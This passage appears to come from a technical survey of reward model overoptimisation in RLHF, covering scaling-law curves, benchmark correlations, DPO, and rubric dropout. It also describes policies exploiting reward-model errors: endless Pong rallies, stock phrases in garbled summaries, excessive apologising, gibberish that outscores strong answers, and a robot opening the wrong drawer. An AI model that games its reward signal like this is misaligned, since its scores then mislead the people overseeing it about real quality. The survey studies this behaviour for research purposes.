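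The theorems also assume that the policy reaches the optimum for the learned reward, whereas real training stops well before that. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, the usual training algorithms. These methods make responses with above-average reward more likely, but a response's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. An overrated response that the policy almost never writes therefore has almost no influence at first.

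They prove this for a simplified policy with one prompt. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on some set of responses, and by at most Δ. Training on the proxy for a time T gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, with no event's probability differing by more than δ, if the set's initial probability is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta \, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the size of the largest feature vector that the policy uses to describe a response. With δ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the set can have an initial probability of up to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for T = 1, but only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for T = 2.

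This answers the rare-style example well over a short training run, since the reward model there errs only on responses the policy rarely writes. But the protection shrinks exponentially with training time. It also requires the reward model to be exactly right about all other responses, and real reward models make errors on common responses too, which can lead the policy towards the rare ones.

### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

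Even a reward model with no errors can be a poor choice if training time is limited. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little among the responses the policy currently tends to write. A reward model that scores three typical responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly, but policy gradient will then shift the policy towards the best one very slowly.

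Razin and colleagues compare reward models on a common scale, so multiplying every score by a hundred does not increase the variance they measure. On this scale, low variance means that a model's large differences in score involve responses the policy rarely writes. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if that model gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

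They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. One reward model ranked every pair exactly as the gold model did, but with smaller gaps between scores, which left a variance of 0.11. Another, trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses, ranked only 66% of such pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the less accurate model raised the gold reward faster. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself, which has no error.

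After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to a perfectly accurate model that Razin and colleagues built to train the policy slowly, and they note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

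The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the best reward model varied from one language model to another. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but nearly equal scores to another's.

Some reward model errors help training. Shang and colleagues consider a policy that can write an excellent response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8, and others with a reward of −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the excellent one, training on the true reward first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response and then stalls. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 has a higher test error, but training on it moves the probability directly to the excellent response.

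They found a similar effect when training a language model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. This didn't happen every time, and when the two constraints were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

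### How well do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Several groups have tested this practice by using many reward models and measuring the results.

*RewardBench 2* presents a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. It also reports an experiment in which 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the others served as proxies. The team tried both best-of-n and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with no KL penalty.

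In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine well-known reward models to train nine copies of one language model by DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They then collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the trained models' responses without knowing which model was which. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models by policy gradient.

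| Source | Reward models | Use | Correlation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

These figures are not strictly comparable, since each group measured accuracy on different data and some correlated ranks instead of raw scores. Still, accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. We should expect this if coverage matters, because reinforcement learning can take the policy further from the rated data.

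It is also easier to predict that a terrible reward model will do worse than a good one than to choose between two good ones. *RewardBench 2* found that, in 17 training runs with PPO, low scores gave a rough warning of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 on one benchmark, where the reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. A weak correlation is not surprising over such a narrow range, but developers choosing among the leading models face the same narrow range.

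The result from human voters deserves the most weight because it doesn't depend on a gold model, but it covers only nine reward models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine points is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.95. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly lower than the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the voters' ratings, perhaps because developers had been competing on it.

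### Choosing a better test

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst category, such as mathematics or coding, predicted the voters' ratings slightly better than its average did (0.80). They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. This fits the theorems, but a difference of 0.03 between correlations from nine models is weak evidence by itself.

Wen and colleagues varied which responses the test compared. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test set mid-ranked responses against poor ones, and for PPO when it set top-ranked responses against mid-ranked ones, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further up the scale. In their experiments, asking for rankings of five responses per prompt instead of two also helped, but testing on the policy's own responses did not help consistently.

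A reward model's usefulness also depends on how well it matches the policy. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models or were trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the top-scoring reward models barely helped. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends that developers apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

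When a reward model writes out its reasoning, a test can check the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* found that a score based on both had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone on the same benchmark. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, may pick wrong answers once the policy changes its style.

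Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where a more accurate judge trained a worse policy. They trained judges of five sizes to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others answered at once. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from a larger gold judge. A similar reversal appeared between saved versions of a single reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

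The gold judge is also a learned model that answers immediately, so it may share the preferences of the judges that did well. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the results can't be attributed to reasoning itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare stories from two of the eight settings, it preferred the policies trained without reasoning in just over half of cases (42 of 80). In one of those settings, the policy trained without reasoning began 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating peaked.

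## How does true quality change as optimisation goes on?

A developer who trains a policy against a reward model has to decide when to stop, because true reward can rise and then fall, as it did in the invented examples above. Testing whether this happens with real language models requires measuring true reward at many points during optimisation, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human raters, and most later work builds on their curves.

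### Measuring the curve with a gold model

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and a gain of 1 is one standard deviation of gold reward.

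With both methods, the average gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing.

Results on individual prompts are much messier than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the smaller proxies ranked "A sponge" highest among ten responses. Among a hundred, the top response was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy reward than "A sponge" but a much lower gold reward. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored the pothole sentence 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so its scores are only a rough guide to how people would judge the answers.

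### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas for the gold reward and kept the ones that fitted best. They measured drift by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises early on, and β sets how strongly it declines later. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

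The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a drift of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because the team had already seen the data it was meant to predict by extrapolation. That formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

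$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad \text{with height } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad \text{with height } \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

If optimisation continues long enough, all of the gain in true quality disappears. With best-of-n, this happens at four times the KL divergence at which quality peaked, and with reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

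The table below uses invented coefficients. α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β is 0.25 for both.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 64 | out of reach | – | 0.64 |

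True quality peaks here at 4 nats of KL divergence with best-of-n and at about 16 with reinforcement learning. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. With best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

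A policy can also change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, and KL divergence counts those changes too. So a divergence of 10 nats isn't comparable across methods, and a limit that is safe for one can't be assumed safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

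### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. A modest fall in β makes a large difference because β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises it from 1.01 to 1.48. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger reward models behave better on unfamiliar responses.

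With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, giving a test loss of 0.684 against 0.693 for random guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and lessened its decline, but α and β did not follow a simple formula. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same test loss were equally robust in best-of-1,000, whether they had reached that loss through size or through data. This result is more encouraging than the theorems of the previous section, though it concerns reward models from a single family, all trained in the same way.

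Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. It didn't exploit the reward model's errors sooner, though one might expect a more capable policy to do so.

### The KL penalty worked like early stopping

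Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. They therefore turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

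They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, so it restrained drift somewhat even in the runs without a penalty.

### What the synthetic judge leaves out

The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice. If they do, the experiments understate the problem. The gold model also defines what is good in these experiments, whereas human raters sometimes prefer a response that only looks like what they wanted. Optimising against human judgements can therefore go wrong even if the reward model predicts those judgements perfectly.

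All the main results come from one set of prompts, although Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves for a model that answers questions by searching the web. The policies were also weak by today's standards, so the formulas are best treated as a good description of one system. Gao and colleagues also used them to predict the benefit of repeatedly retraining the reward model, which a later section covers.

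### How much does more data buy?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They focused on the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had no clean formula.

Their theory starts from a simplified world in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. People make $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the policy may drift by at most $K$ nats, then its gain in true reward is at most

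$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the others. At best, the policy can pick the top relevant response among those compared, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and at most 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times more data raises the limit by less than 40%.

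This world has no generalisation from one response to a similar one, which is the whole purpose of a reward model, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. The team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward for each. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99% of the variation, against 80% for one in $\sqrt{M}$, and a line in $\ln M$ fit nearly as well as the one in $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The growth remained slow when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels.

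The drift worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy or use human preferences.

### Evidence from human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived a formula for the early part of the curve and checked it against real people's ratings of summaries, translations and stories. For a small drift,

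$$\text{gain in human rating} \approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}$$

This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with $A$ in place of α and $B$ in place of −β. But $A$ and $B$ can be calculated before any optimisation. $A$ is √2 times the covariance between human rating and proxy reward, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, then $A$ is 0.71, and a drift of 0.1 nats raises the average human rating by about 0.22 before the correction from $B$.

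Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the rest. Using both terms gave smaller errors than using $A$ alone. However, their tests stopped at 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 can reach 0.19 nats. A negative $B$ means that the gains are starting to slow, but the formula doesn't predict whether they later reverse. The human ratings therefore support the rising part of the curve but don't test the peak.

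Some direct human evidence also shows true quality falling. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators judged a policy at two points during ordinary PPO training. It had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although the proxy reward rose throughout. Two measurements can't locate the peak, but this evidence of a decline, at least, doesn't depend on a synthetic judge.

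### Methods with no separate reward model

DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, treats

$$\beta \ln \frac{\text{probability under the policy}}{\text{probability under the reference policy}}$$

as the reward of a response, and adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards fit the human choices. (This β is the strength of the drift penalty, not the coefficient of Gao and colleagues.) With no separate reward model to exploit, one might hope that overoptimisation would go away.

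In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the penalty on drift from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. As the allowed drift increased, win rates rose and then fell. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weaker penalties, most policies peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

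The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. So there is good evidence that true quality rises and then falls, but not for the exact shape of the curve.

The smallest model's quality began to decline almost at once, while the largest model, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

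Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two raters compared the first two and disagreed. If the reference policy gives those two the same probability, any trained policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that splits its output evenly between them and one that almost always gives the third response, which nobody has rated. When the team trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

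### Checklists, and a remedy that drops some of the items

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for the same curve in training with rubrics. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against that question's checklist of about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The cheap judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, both graded these answers, and the researchers used the stronger judge's score as the gold score.

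The gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then slipped to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell much more, from 67.5% to about 46%. A fixed difference in generosity between the judges would not explain the divergence, because it would have kept the curves parallel. Late in training the answers had become templates full of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content.

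The remedy is to ignore a random part of each checklist, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, when calculating the reward. The selection changes at every training step, but within a step all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time.

Randomly dropping criteria during training leaves the average ranking of answers roughly unchanged, so any benefit has to come from the added noise. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by meeting a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. If training drops each criterion half the time, both answers have an expected lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a more reliable signal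 from being better in several ways. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

The table gives gold scores in per cent. "Late average" covers steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size and topic | Peak, full checklist | Late average, full checklist | Late average, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
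| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With the largest policy on science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. In every row, stopping at the peak with the full checklist would have given a higher gold score than the late average with dropout. A developer who can occasionally run a stronger judge may therefore gain more from stopping on time than from dropout. Dropout requires nothing extra, so it makes most sense when no such judge is available, or as an added safeguard when one is.

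Some of the smaller gains may also be luck, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. The team ran only one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. With dropout, it scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score is no better than training without dropout. The 7-point gain on science is less likely to be luck.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If a checklist states the same requirement twice, independent 50% dropout removes both copies only a quarter of the time, and the policy can still earn the reward the rest of the time. Dropping the copies together removes the requirement half of the time. Grouped dropout raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from a setting that was repeated, and the earlier pair of runs there favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

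### Is the decline inevitable?

Continued optimisation does not always lower true quality, although Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call an eventual fall "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but optimising them does no harm. The same review describes a theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

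A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have got worse from the start of training. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, and the model may have improved briefly before step 15. The overall decline is not in doubt, however, because on a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had originally answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had originally got wrong.

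Raychev and colleagues found both declines and steady gains in quality in their story-writing experiments. They used larger models than Gao and colleagues did, with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters, proxy judges of up to 14 billion and policies of up to 8 billion. They rated each policy in Elo points, which are based on pairwise wins. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and finished at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the final one about 85% of the time. But other policies were rated highest at the end of training, after about 460 steps.

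Averaged over eight matched settings, ratings fell from their peak to the finish by 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 points with judges that answered immediately. A 60-point gap means the peak version beats the final version about 59% of the time. Part of the drop may again be due to the optimizer's curse, because the peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings.

With reasoning judges, the true quality of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and that of the 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, while the two smaller policies kept improving almost to the end of training. Larger policies therefore seemed to peak earlier, an effect that Gao and colleagues did not find. However, Gao and colleagues measured the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training steps, so the larger policies may only have moved away from their initial state in fewer steps.

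Raychev and colleagues also weakened the penalty on drift in steps, from a strength of 0.1 to 0.002, using a judge that answered immediately. The highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the weakest penalty gave the best result. These policies were most likely still on the rising part of the curve. A developer can't tell from a run that ends there how far away the peak is, or whether there is one.

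## What do policies find when they exploit a reward model?

When proxy reward rises and true reward falls, we know the policy has found errors in the reward model, but we don't know which ones. To find out, someone has to watch the policy play or read its responses. The clearest early examples come from Atari games, where researchers can check the policy against the game's real score.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

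Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons between clips throughout training. To test how much this mattered, they also fitted reward models only to comparisons from the start of training. A program made the 5,500 comparisons for each game by checking which clip had earned more points, so careless raters can't explain the results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

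The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few won. A model can fit those clips well without rewarding won points, and it would then give an endless rally the highest possible score.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models on nine games. Normally, their policy first imitated an expert's recorded games, then trained for 50 million steps while the reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. In most of these experiments, too, a program made the comparisons from the real score. For the test, they froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch.

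The new policy didn't do significantly better in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The published curves show one run per game.

In most games, these reward models tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps, though less closely over 25 steps, which is under two seconds of play. Ibarz and colleagues say that this imprecise timing made some games exploitable. For example, a reward model might give credit just before the player picks up a key, when only the pickup earns points. In normal play the two events go together, so the mistake is harmless. But a policy could repeatedly approach the key and back away, collecting predicted reward without scoring.

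Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind when people or programs kept judging the policy's current behaviour. A later section covers this remedy.

### Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar responses

The Atari experiments suggest that reward models fail on unfamiliar behaviour, but they don't directly compare the models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* makes this comparison for language models.

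The researchers used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to relabel 30,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They also trained each proxy to predict the next token in its training responses. They used these predictions as a rough test of familiarity, calling a response unsupported if it contained any token with a predicted probability of zero at that point. They then paired each response that policies wrote during reinforcement learning with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher.

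They agreed 75.91% of the time for supported responses, about as often as on the ordinary test set, but only 58.10% of the time for unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the proxy lost more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing. This drop is much larger than in the earlier survey experiment with translated prompts and swapped words. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

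Some of the gap may have other causes. Unsupported responses are more common late in training, when the policy has had more time to find responses that the proxy overrates, so selection probably adds to the disagreement. The gold model was also learned, from 57,000 comparisons, and its scores for strange text may be unreliable too. Human ratings of the unsupported pairs would show how often the gold model was right.

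### Garbled summaries, apologies and long answers

Some exploits are obvious to any reader. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) prints summaries of Reddit posts from a policy that had been trained too hard against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by complaints about long-term fitness and a plea for help. The misspelt phrase "stubbornly postponees" also appears in its summaries of a post about a work computer and one about unemployment. The policy had learned to use a few high-scoring phrases regardless of the subject.

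Other exploits start from reasonable behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising, and training collapsed. This is a single case without measurements, but Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of his course on RLHF, also lists excessive apology among the typical signs of overoptimisation in early chat models, along with hedging, repetition and stock openings such as "Certainly!"

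Length is the best-known example, but a less clear one. Huang and colleagues trained two language models against a frozen reward model, using four standard reinforcement learning methods. Average answer length grew by 31% to 47% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15% to 21% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, hardly changed. The Qwen model started at 6.4 and finished at 6.3 or 6.4, depending on the method.

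The extra length was not all padding. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 15.8% to about 26%. With a statistical correction for length, it rose from 15.5% to about 22%, so more than half of the improvement remained.

People also tend to like long answers, which Lambert says ordinary users find more thorough, helpful and trustworthy. A reward model that favours length may therefore be predicting its raters' preferences correctly, at least within the range of lengths they saw. Beyond that range, as in the example from Gao and colleagues, rewarding length becomes an extrapolation error.

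### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for text that any reader would reject but a reward model would score highly. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained a language model to get higher scores from this model, without penalizing drift, and used a set-up that let the output depart entirely from ordinary language.

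| Text | Average score | Share that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Nonsense, first version of the search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense, second version of the search | 43.8 | 100% |

The reward model correctly gave most nonsense, including random text, low scores, and the search found rare exceptions. Being unfamiliar was therefore not enough to earn text a high score. Before training, only about 1% of the second version's outputs beat GPT-5's answers. Both versions succeeded more than 90% of the time against another reward model, built on Qwen.

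Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with a low test error could contain such a flaw. Zhang and colleagues found one in a reward model that developers use, but they were deliberately looking for flaws. A normal training run may not reach such extremely overrated nonsense, because it starts from fluent text and usually includes a penalty for drift. Huang and colleagues used the same reward model in their dialogue experiments, and their policies became wordier but still improved on AlpacaEval.

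### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the cases so far, a person who looked at the trained policy's behaviour would soon notice a problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that is easier to miss because the policy also gets better at its task.

Researchers trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that looks at eight images of an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. A simulator recorded what actually happened. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one further out instead. For comparison, they also trained policies on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's record of task completion. They then tested some of the policies on a real robot, with 120 trials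 for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who monitored only the success rate would have been pleased with Robometer. The curves in the previous section wouldn't have shown a problem either, because true success was still rising.

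Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have helped much, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in at least three quarters of the failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but not whether it was the right one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

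Robometer didn't need to rank wrong-drawer failures above successes for training to make them more common. They only had to score above the average attempt. The starting policy's successes had an average score of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. As in the earlier example with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales. With β = 0.5, and treating all attempts with the same outcome as having the same score, we get:

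| Outcome | Share before | Multiplier before rescaling | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.43 | 47% |

This is close to what happened in training, although we chose β ourselves. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced attempts that had achieved little.

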